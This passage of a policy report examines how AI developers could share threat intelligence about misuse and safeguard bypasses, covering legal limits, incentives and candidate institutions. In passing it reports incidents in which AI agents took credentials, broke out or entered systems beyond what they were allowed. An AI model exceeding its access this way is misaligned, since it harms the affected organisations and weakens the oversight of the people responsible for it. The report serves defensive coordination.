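Analysts may also lack the time to keep four records during an attack. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection by contacting each other directly, without a shared system. In the first hours, a case number, a named lead and a way to reach the other companies' analysts are probably enough. The lead can complete the remaining entries later.

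The companies could test the arrangement with a method Endsley developed for pilots. She stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the participants what is happening. In an exercise for AI developers, the organiser could ask each company's analysts which cases are open, what they think explains those cases and what the other companies are about to do. Wrong answers would show whether the analysts had missed an entry, misunderstood it or failed to think ahead.

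Attackers will also want to read the records. During the July attack, agents obtained working access tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, and on 19 July they read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A company that discusses its response on systems like these may reveal its plans to the attacker. The records should be kept on separate systems with separate logins, and each company should keep the telephone numbers of the other companies' duty analysts on paper.

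## What do law and competition permit and discourage?

Threat intelligence records can create legal problems for the companies that keep them. A record may contain a customer's private data, and a shared plan to ban someone can look like an agreement among competitors to refuse service. US law protects companies that exchange certain security information, but Congress wrote it with attacks on computers in mind, and the protection has repeatedly come close to expiring. Even where sharing is legal, a company may prefer to receive warnings without sending any.

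### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" even if another law would forbid it. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* requires them to do so for a cybersecurity purpose and to keep the information secure. Before sending an indicator, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over exchanges that meet these conditions.

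The recipient has to follow any lawful limits the sender sets. A label such as TLP:AMBER+STRICT is normally just a convention, but it probably has some legal force between companies that rely on the Act. The Forum's limits on use may also have some. Nobody has to share, and the Act doesn't require a recipient to act on a warning or warn others.

Companies get further protection when they send indicators to the federal government. According to the U.S. Code, officials must withhold the information from freedom of information requests, the sender keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege, and regulators can't use the information against lawful activities. But protection from lawsuits generally requires companies to use the Department of Homeland Security's reporting process. This could matter for Gold Eagle, which is based at the Treasury. A report sent through Homeland Security's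 CISA is probably safer than an e-mail to a Treasury official.

### An address, a bypass and a biology question

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) determine what the Act covers. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify an attribute of a cybersecurity threat, such as a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A defensive measure is a technique or other step that detects, prevents or reduces such a threat, provided it doesn't seriously harm someone else's system without their consent.

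A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and actions that only violate a consumer service's terms.

**An attacker's address** is the easiest case. In the earlier example, Developer A warned about a user who wanted code to test stolen passwords on hospital suppliers' login pages. The user's network address helps identify a threat to those suppliers' systems, so it is probably an indicator. Developer A can also include the user's e-mail address, because it is directly related to the threat. If the same person were running a dating scam or propaganda campaign, the Act would probably not apply, since deceiving people does not usually harm a computer system.

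**A safeguard bypass** is harder to classify. A security control protects a system or its data against unauthorised harm. A filter that stops a model from revealing a customer's files does this, but a filter that stops it from explaining how to alter a biological virus mainly protects people outside the system. A developer could argue that any bypass harms the model's integrity, because it makes the model do what its operator has forbidden. A critic could answer that the model is working normally and the user has only broken the terms of service. The argument for coverage is much stronger if the bypass helps people hack other systems, because the bypass is then part of a threat to those systems.

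A user's biology questions almost certainly fall outside the Act. The chikungunya grant application described experiments on a virus that infects people, and nothing in it threatened a computer.

| Item | Is it an indicator? | Is the matching defence a defensive measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's address | Yes, if the attacker threatens a computer system | Yes, for example a rule that blocks the address |
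| Safeguard bypass | Probably, if it exposes data or helps with hacking; doubtful if it only unlocks biology | The same answer applies to a classifier that detects the bypass |
| User's biology questions | Almost certainly not | No, because a biology classifier does not protect a system or its data |

Sharing can still be legal when the Act doesn't apply, but the company must comply with ordinary antitrust, privacy and contract law without the Act's special protection. This is a serious gap for AI developers because biological misuse is one of the main risks the Forum wants its members to discuss.

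### The 11 December deadline

The Act was due to end on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September 2026, moved the end date to 11 December, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) reports.

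Congress had not extended the Act again by the start of December. International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still* reports that talks on 1 December about another temporary funding law produced no agreement. The White House suggested a measure running to 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A new funding law would keep the Act in force only if Congress included an extension, as it did in September.

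Section 1706 of the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations support it. But a 50–46 Senate vote in July wasn't enough to open debate on the Senate's version, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns.

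If the Act lapses, it will still protect sharing that happened before the lapse. Companies could also keep sharing under ordinary law, as many apparently did last time. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says that the 2025 lapse seems to have had limited real effect. Congress made its February 2026 renewal of the Act retroactive, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. But a company's lawyers can't count on retroactive renewal during a lapse. Industry groups told House leaders that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, although they were lobbying for its renewal.

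### Security data and business plans

Antitrust law bars competitors from working together to raise prices, divide up customers or otherwise weaken competition. The 2015 Act exempts exchanges of indicators and defensive measures, as well as help with investigating or preventing a cybersecurity threat. But according to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

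The ban on exchanging customer lists could affect the earlier comparison of 5,000 banned users. A few addresses linked to one attack are easy to defend as indicators, but a list of everyone a developer has banned for any reason looks more like a customer list. Encrypted matching would reduce this problem. The rule on boycotts is a reason for each company to decide independently whom to ban. Developers can warn one another about a user, but an agreement to all refuse a particular business could be hard to justify, especially if that business competes with them.

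Information the Act doesn't cover can still be safe to share. In 2014, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* said that properly designed exchanges of threat data were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies usually judge such an exchange by its overall effect on competition. They look at why the companies are sharing, what the information is, and whether it could help them raise prices or reduce output, quality or innovation. Technical details such as the source of an attack are very different from future prices or business plans. The agencies are more concerned about sharing current and future plans than historical information.

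The agencies relied on a case from 2000, when the Electric Power Research Institute wanted energy companies to exchange information about security weaknesses and, eventually, live attacks. The Justice Department did not object, because the participants would discuss only security and had ruled out talking about prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

AI developers may find it harder to keep these subjects apart. Suppose Developer A learns that its unreleased model can find serious flaws in hospital software. The other developers need to know what kind of flaw it finds and how to test their own models for the same ability, but not the model's price or launch date. But the warning reveals that A has a more capable model coming, and a competitor might change its plans because of it. A could delay the warning until the model is public, but that would leave the hospitals exposed for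 longer. It could also send the test to a small security team that has no role in product decisions.

The 2014 statement explains how two agencies intend to enforce antitrust law, but it doesn't bind courts. State governments and private companies can also bring antitrust cases. The statement therefore only reduces the risk of sharing, while the 2015 Act's exemption largely removes that risk for the information it covers.

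### What officials and companies said in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson called such requests for antitrust exemptions suspicious, though he was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company didn't need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

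Other officials also thought existing law was sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said an exemption is unnecessary because antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Both statements appear in Mondaq, along with a report that the department was considering new guidance.

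The two sides are partly talking about different things. Sharing a bypass is close to what the agencies approved in 2014. An agreement to delay new models would limit what the companies sell, which is much closer to the conduct antitrust law exists to prevent. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Companies that want better threat intelligence would benefit from keeping their sharing separate from that dispute.

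Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption for information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would fill much of the gap left by the 2015 Act. The Korean journalist 김 wrote in September that the proposal was reportedly part of the defence bill but was unlikely to pass in 2026 (*오픈AI "앤스로픽·구글 딥마인드와 AI 안전 협력 중"*).

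Companies can describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to object, as the electricity institute did, without waiting for Congress to act. The developers sharing information about distillation could do the same. A request that named the data fields, the people who would see them and the subjects that would be off limits would be easier to assess than a general request for permission to discuss safety.

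### Meetings with the government

Companies also lost a protected way to meet federal officials. The Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006 and ended it in March 2025. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires open meetings and public records when a federal agency seeks advice from a group of outsiders. CIPAC was exempt, so a power company could describe a weakness privately to officials and other companies.

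ANCHOR-CI is CIPAC's successor. The Homeland Security Act, which supplied CIPAC's exemption, allows the Department of Homeland Security to exempt an advisory committee from the open-meeting rules. Such an exemption does not change antitrust or privacy law. It also doesn't help when two developers talk without the government, because the open-meeting rules never applied to those conversations.

It is also unclear how well a council organised around critical infrastructure would suit AI developers. The 2024 presidential memorandum on critical infrastructure does not include AI among its 16 sectors. Google and Microsoft already belong to the information technology sector, but a developer that only makes models may be less sure whether it does. If ANCHOR-CI is to host discussions of AI misuse, its members will need to know whether its remit includes biological threats and whether the exemption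 covers technical working groups as well as formal meetings.

### Disclosing what users write

Prompts are often more private than network data. People ask AI models about their illnesses, employers and relationships, and a report about one harmful request can easily include other parts of the conversation.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what certain communication and data storage services can disclose. They generally can't give the contents of a customer's messages to another company without consent. Exceptions include disclosures needed to protect the service's own rights or property, and disclosures to the government, but not to a competitor, in emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury. A service can generally give account details, such as an e-mail address, to another company, but it needs legal grounds to give them to the government.

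Congress wrote these rules long before chatbots existed, and it isn't clear whether they apply to every AI service. The 2015 Act overrides them for indicators, so Developer A could send the part of a prompt needed to describe a hacking method, but it could not rely on the Act to send a researcher's questions about a virus.

A developer's own promises can also limit sharing, because the 2015 Act does not override contracts or terms of service. A developer that has promised a hospital not to disclose the hospital's prompts may still have to keep that promise. It would help if the terms clearly said that the developer may share information about serious misuse with other developers.

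In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which can include a network address. A company needs a legal basis for sharing this information. Network security counts as a legitimate interest under the regulation, but the company must still weigh it against the person's rights and share only what that purpose requires. Stricter rules apply to health data and to data about criminal offences, so it is risky to call a user a criminal when the evidence supports only suspicion.

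Under the GDPR, a company that gets personal data from someone other than the person it concerns normally has to inform that person within a month. Doing so could warn an attacker, but there is an exception when informing the person would seriously harm the purpose of using the data. Hashing an e-mail address doesn't necessarily avoid these rules. In 2025, the EU's highest court held that coded data might not count as personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But developers share hashes so that others with the same customer can recognise them, and for those recipients the hashes may still be personal data.

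The safest first message describes the method without identifying the user. If Developer B finds similar activity, the companies can decide whether they need to compare accounts. In the biology case, Developer A might report that an intermediary platform is sending requests to different models depending on which one is likely to refuse. Developer B could look for such a platform without receiving any scientist's name or research. Sharing in stages takes longer than sending the whole file, so it is less suitable when someone may be about to cause serious harm.

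### Does a warning create a duty to report?

Companies also worry that sharing information with each other will create duties to report to regulators, which is one reason the Forum wants to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting. The 2015 Act does not remove reporting duties under other laws.

Those duties often depend on what a company knows. Under the GDPR, a company usually has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

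Suppose A tells B that someone is selling the passwords of B's customers. The tip might be wrong, so B can first investigate whether a breach has occurred. If B confirms one, its 72-hour reporting deadline starts. The tip has brought that deadline forward, but the duty to report comes from the breach. If B ignored the tip to avoid finding out, it would leave its customers exposed and could face a more serious penalty later.

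Companies have more reason to fear legal exposure when they share guesses and near misses. An analyst may write "we probably lost control of this agent" before anyone has checked, and the other side in a later lawsuit might quote it as an admission. The 2015 Act preserves legal privilege when a company shares indicators with the federal government, but it has no equivalent clause for sharing between companies. A company can therefore weaken its legal position by sending its lawyers' assessment to a competitor.

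A sensible law could stop regulators from treating a company's early warning to other companies as proof of a violation, while still requiring a formal report once the company has confirmed what happened. In November, the federal AI task force discussed how to encourage critical industries to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it has not announced any new protection.

### Why companies may withhold information anyway

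Legal protection doesn't give a company a reason to spend its analysts' time helping a competitor. In the model from Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn's *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), companies that share information can reach the same level of security at a lower cost. But each company does even better by free-riding, using the others' information while withholding its own, so without some incentive to contribute, they share and invest too little.

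Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more optimistic about sharing between competitors in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, companies compete for customers, and sharing information and investing in security reinforce each other. They found that sharing is more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes. This could well apply to AI developers, whose customers can often switch models easily. Both articles are theoretical, so they help explain when sharing might work but can't show how AI companies behave.

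In a simple game that models the problem, developers A and B each decide whether to share a report with the other. Sharing lowers the sender's payoff by 2, for example through analysts' time and legal review, and raises its rival's payoff by 5.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | Both get 0 |

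If B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by sharing. Either way, A ends up 2 better off by withholding its report, and B has the same choice. If they meet only once, both withhold and get 0, although each would have gotten 3 if both had shared.

The result can change if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that after each exchange there is a probability *p* of another one, and that each company stops sharing for good once the other has withheld a report. A company that always shares can expect a total of 3 / (1 − *p*), while a company that withholds gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing therefore yields more when *p* is above 0.4. When *p* is 0.9, sharing yields 30, compared with 5 for withholding.

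Even a small legal risk could stop some companies from sharing, while those that expect a long relationship would carry on. If a lapse in the 2015 Act gave each report a 1% chance of causing a lawsuit costing 100, each report would cost an extra 1 on average. The benefit of mutual sharing would fall from 3 to 2 per round, and the chance of another exchange would have to exceed 60% for sharing to remain worthwhile.

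The calculation also assumes that companies notice when another company withholds a report, but B may never learn that A had a useful one. If B discovers only one in ten withheld reports, the chance of another exchange must exceed about 87% for sharing to be in A's interest.

### What exclusion can do

In a larger group, the members can exclude a company that doesn't contribute and continue without it. Suppose six developers each write one report per round. Sharing a report still leaves the sender 2 worse off, but it now gives each of the other five a benefit of 5. A member that shares gets 25 from the others and loses 2, for a net gain of 23. Withholding its report saves it 2 in that round but loses it 23 in every later round, because the others exclude it. If the others always notice withholding, a member is better off sharing as long as the chance of another round is above 8%.

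The advantage depends on how the sender's losses grow with the number of recipients. If the sender also loses 2 for every additional recipient, because each is another competitor that learns about its weaknesses, it loses 10 per report and the threshold returns to 40%. Exclusion also hurts the remaining members, whose gain falls from 23 to 18 in the original example because they lose one source of reports, so they may threaten exclusion and then decide against it.

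A quota for reports would punish a company that had nothing to send and encourage members to send worthless reports to meet it. It's better to require useful replies. When one company asks whether another has seen an address, the second should search and answer, even if it finds nothing. The group could occasionally compare these replies with what later emerges in public cases.

The law affects who can withhold threat information to encourage companies to contribute. Under the 2015 Act, sharing an indicator with one company doesn't give that company or any other a right to receive more. A private group therefore has some freedom to require contributions, although it shouldn't use that requirement to keep out a commercial rival. The Act doesn't allow a federal agency to require companies to supply indicators in order to receive them. A government clearinghouse that relies on the Act would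 have to keep sending warnings to companies that never contribute, and would need another way to persuade them to take part.

Real companies may have reasons to share that the game leaves out. A bypass that causes a disaster at one developer could lead customers to distrust the others or governments to restrict the whole industry. If helping a rival spares the sender an average loss of more than 2, the sender should share even if it expects nothing in return. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish free threat reports, which may improve their reputations and help them recruit investigators. These benefits are greatest for cases a company is proud to have solved. A report that reveals a company's own failed safeguard is more embarrassing and may be more useful to other developers, so an exchange has to give companies enough reason to send one.

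## Who should run the exchange, and who should belong to it?

Whoever runs an exchange decides who receives a report, how quickly they receive it and what happens to a company that never sends one. The Frontier Model Forum already does part of this work. The US government has promised a new information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. ISACs are membership bodies through which an industry exchanges threat intelligence, and existing ones say they can handle AI threats themselves. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, wants a separate center shared by developers and intelligence agencies.

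### An industry body

The Forum's main advantage is that it already exists and its six members have signed an agreement. They can also discuss ways around a model's biology safeguards, which most cybersecurity bodies have no reason to handle. No government official sits in on the exchange, so an analyst can share a guess with less worry that a regulator will use it.

The Forum's weak point is independence. Its members pay for it, so it is badly placed to discipline them. If its staff found out that one member had kept quiet for two months about a bypass that also worked on the others' models, the Forum would lose a funder and a source of reports by expelling that member, and the public would probably never hear about the case. The Forum also has no classified intelligence to offer, and the hospitals and banks that attackers target don't belong to it. As of December 2026, it does not appear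 to have named any participant from outside its membership.

### A new center for AI threats

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC and gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, such as water or finance.

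The best reason to build an AI-ISAC is its reach, since under the plan it would share intelligence "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". When Anthropic discovered that GTG-1002 was attacking about 30 organisations, it had to notify them itself. With an AI-ISAC, a developer could send one warning to a center whose staff know whom to call at each target.

The objection to a government center is that it may duplicate what others already do. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said the government wanted to get the center right so that the industry wouldn't later create "a separate, parallel group". By then, the Forum's members had been sharing under their agreement for almost a year. Andersen also wanted to avoid copying private initiatives and to balance government and industry leadership, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. A draft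 memo with several options but no launch date was circulating among agencies. The government does not appear to have opened the center by December, 17 months after the plan.

### The ISACs that already exist

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), thinks the government should drop the idea of a separate ISAC for AI. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools an attacker might use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is useful because it looks at all the threats its members face and tells them which matter most. The government can already send its intelligence on AI threats to the existing ISACs through procedures they trust.

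This argument is convincing for the organisations under attack. A bank that receives better-written fake invoices needs to know how to recognise them more than it needs to know which model wrote them. Its ISAC knows how banks pay invoices, and the ISACs share information with one another through a national council.

The comparison with phishing works less well for AI developers. The developer of a hosted model can look up who is misusing it and cut them off, but needs other developers' help to find the same user elsewhere. No company can do this for phishing, because attackers don't all have to log in to one service. Biological misuse and distillation are also far from an ISAC's usual work. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome too, since a new center would compete with it for members and government attention. It already has dedicated forums for AI threats, but doesn't say whether any frontier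 developers take part.

### A center shared with the intelligence agencies

None of these bodies could routinely give a developer secret intelligence on subjects such as a foreign weapons program. Hersman argues that no existing structure combines legal authority, secure computers and enough people with high-level security clearances. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where government and company staff would analyse threats together and test models using classified information. It would start with biology, where she thinks a crisis is coming and no established channel exists.

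Intelligence agencies may know which laboratories are trying to build a weapon but not what those laboratories ask AI models, while developers see the questions but often can't tell who is asking. Both kinds of information would be useful in a case like the virologists' platform described earlier.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, asked lawmakers for "good and quick and sensitive channels" to report new AI threats, according to Axios. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, says agencies can already share cyber threat intelligence with AI companies, although sharing some of it would reveal secret sources.

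Hersman proposes to protect sources with a "tear line", a line in a secret report below which the text is written for people with a lower clearance or none. Suppose an intercepted call reveals that a military laboratory buys access to AI models through a trading company. A few cleared people could read about the call above the line, while the developer's ordinary analysts would see only the trading company's name and the virus to look for.

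The companies would have to trust the center, and many have little reason to after the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Hersman recognises this and wants firewalls that keep regulators and police from using what companies report to punish them, a share for companies in governing the center, and a rule that companies send no identifiable user logs. But a firewall is hard to check from outside. If an agency opens an investigation a week after a developer's report, the developer can't tell whether the report caused it.

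Staffing is another limit. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and include only US citizens, which would exclude some of the researchers who understand the models best. Sharing can also be legally riskier than staying silent, because a company that sends weapons-related findings to the wrong person may break export control rules. A formal center could settle who may receive such findings, though Hersman thinks Congress may need to change some of the rules.

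She hoped the government would include the center in work ordered by a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies. If the 120 days began with the memorandum, they ended on 3 October. No such center appears to have opened.

### Choosing between them

Two of the four bodies do not exist yet, so their entries below are estimates based on the plans.

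| | Classified information | Trust | Speed | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None of its own | High among members | Hours, if the sender acts promptly | Of government, but not of its members | Six developers |
| AI-ISAC | Possible through its government partners | Depends on who leads it | Unknown | Depends on who leads it | Potentially every critical industry |
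| Existing ISACs | Some, through established procedures | High among their members | Hours for ordinary warnings | Of government and mostly of AI developers | Many industries, few specialists in AI misuse |
| Fusion center | The most, for a few cleared people | Low at first | Slow when somebody has to declassify a report | Shared control by government and companies | A few developers and agencies, perhaps allies later |

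No option in the table is best on every criterion, and the right choice often depends on the information being shared. A safeguard bypass that works on several models should go through the Forum to the developers that can repair it. A list of hospital passwords that a criminal tested with an AI model belongs with the hospitals' ISAC, while the intercepted call needs something like Hersman's center. Hersman also doesn't want her center to replace the other bodies.

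If several bodies share threat intelligence, each needs a contact at the others. If a developer tells the Forum about the user testing hospital passwords, but the Forum has no contact at the hospitals' ISAC, the developers may all ban the user while the hospitals go on using the stolen passwords. Naming a contact is much cheaper than building a new center, and the Forum could do it now.

### Whom should a developer call in the government?

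CISA offered an answer in January 2025, when its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings companies and agencies together to plan for cyberattacks, published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. A company that finds an attack on an AI system, or a flaw in one, can use the playbook's checklists to decide what to report, such as how it discovered the problem, which system is affected and what traces the attacker left. CISA can then compare the report with others and warn organisations that may be at risk. Taking part is voluntary. The playbook is about cybersecurity, so it doesn't cover a user's questions about a biological virus.

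CISA does not appear to have published any case of a company following the playbook, so it is unclear whether anyone uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by contacting each other directly. CISA has also lost many of the staff who would respond to companies. An industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said that job cuts and doubts about the agency's future had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The remaining staff also seemed less free to work with companies than before.

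A newer group may take over part of this role. On 4 October, President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton chairs it, and its leaders include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who is suspicious of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027.

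The task force has three subcommittees. One coordinates with private infrastructure operators, one deals with incident reporting and response, and one examines law enforcement. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair, is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

On 12 November, the members discussed Michael's progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. They also discussed the legal worries of infrastructure operators that report attacks, but adopted no rule, as EconoTimes notes. Public descriptions of Michael's system cover what companies will tell the government, but not whether other developers would receive any information in return. If they wouldn't, the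 system would be incident reporting in the Forum's sense, not an exchange.

Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" conversations with companies, but he also calls the task force "the cop on the beat" and is considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He cited Anthropic's test agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department over the summer. A company may be less candid with people who can punish it. But a voluntary exchange can't do much about a company that prefers to say nothing, and several AI companies disclosed breakouts by their agents only weeks or months later, some only after independent researchers had found them.

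CISA has been absent from the public discussions of the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warn that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. The task force could set the rules and CISA could receive the reports, but the government has not announced such an arrangement.

### The planned standards body

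Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing an organisation of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

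The reported plans for SAFA do not include exchanging threat intelligence. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the journalist 李 lists the planned tasks: supporting outside testing before models are released, writing rules for how developers report incidents, working out how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and accrediting auditors. The founders have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself.

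SAFA could still make an exchange work better. If its reporting rules defined an incident and set a deadline, developers would know when to warn each other. Its auditors could also check whether a company had told the others about a serious bypass. The Forum has never said that it checks this.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are modeling the authority, SAFA, on FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves. A federal agency supervises FINRA, but the companies plan to start SAFA without government oversight. They had wanted to form a joint body with the government, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new controls, and the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first. Critics fear that SAFA will keep competitors, especially open-weight developers,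 from helping to write the standards.

Meta isn't expected to be among the first companies SAFA evaluates, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Yet Meta has joined the Forum's sharing agreement. Companies may find it easier to warn each other about attackers than to agree on how safe their products must be. If so, it would be a mistake to require companies to accept SAFA's standards before they can share threat intelligence, because that could drive away a company that already shares.

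### Companies and governments outside the Forum

A developer such as xAI, which runs its own model for many users, could act on most of the information the Forum's members exchange, because it can search its accounts, ban people and repair its safeguards. Leaving it out means that an attacker who has lost access to six services can still try a seventh.

Companies that release open-weight models can do less with a warning, but they can test the next version against a reported bypass before releasing it. Many also offer the same model as an online service, where they can search for the attacker as any other developer would.

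Cloud companies can help when an attacker uses an open-weight model and the developer can't see what it is doing. An attacker who doesn't own powerful computers has to rent them, and the company that rents them out may be able to shut the model down. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already belong to the Forum, but smaller hosts such as Modal, from which the agents attacked Hugging Face, don't. A host usually can't read its customers' conversations, so it needs network addresses or account details more than descriptions of suspicious prompts.

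Governments outside the United States mostly want developers to report to them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Australia announced a similar plan in November 2026, after a review of how OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement includes no limits on how officials may use what a company reports, though the review recommended exploring protections for companies that report near misses.

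The UK's AI Security Institute is closer to what an exchange needs, because it tests several developers' models. If it finds a bypass that works on three companies' models, it can tell all three on the same day. Hersman thinks a fully joint international center would take too long to negotiate and suggests connecting national bodies, starting with CAISI and the British institute.

### More members, more leaks

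Wider membership, like a wider embargo, reaches more users but raises the risk of a leak. Suppose that protecting every user of AI models is worth 100 points. Six large developers serve 80% of users, ten smaller ones another 15%, and 84 start-ups and hosts the remaining 5%. Each recipient again has a 1% chance of leaking the report, independently of the others. The table shows the points left after subtracting the expected damage from a leak.

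| If the report leaks | 6 recipients | 16 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little damage (5 points), such as an address the attacker can easily replace | 80 | 94 | 97 |
| Moderate damage (50), such as an ordinary bypass | 77 | 88 | 68 |
| Severe damage (200), such as a bypass that helps with biological weapons | 68 | 65 | −27 |

All 100 companies should get the address, 16 should get the ordinary bypass, and only six should get the most dangerous one. With these numbers, expanding from six recipients to 16 does more good than harm if a leak would do less than about 167 points of damage, while expanding from 16 to 100 does so only if a leak would do less than about 10. An exchange that sends every report to the same companies will therefore either leave people unprotected or spread dangerous secrets too widely.

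Companies differ in how well they keep secrets. One recipient with a 10% chance of leaking adds about as much risk as ten with a 1% chance each. An exchange should therefore look at an applicant's security more closely than its size. The Forum's requirement that members work at scale would exclude a small company with excellent security and few users.

The sender can also share different parts of a report with different members. All 16 companies might learn that a new kind of bypass exists and how to detect it, while only the six receive the working prompts. If the sender words each copy slightly differently, it can trace a leaked copy to its recipient, although a careful leaker can prevent this by rewriting the text.

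### Chinese developers

Whether to admit Chinese companies is the hardest membership question. US developers accuse several of them of copying models through distillation, and a lab that joined discussions of distillation would learn how the others detect it. But attackers use Chinese models too, and only someone with access to DeepSeek's records could tell whether the phishing group described earlier used its models.

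A narrower exchange could cover only dangers that both sides want to avoid, such as a bypass that makes models help with biological weapons. Each company would still have to consider what the other's government might learn. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, so anyone who tells a Chinese manufacturer about an unpatched flaw should expect officials to hear of it. A Chinese lab would have the same worry about a US center that works with the National Security Agency.

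The US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up their own channel for AI incidents. The US government announced it on 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, and said the two countries would also hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government appears to have described an incident handled through the channel.

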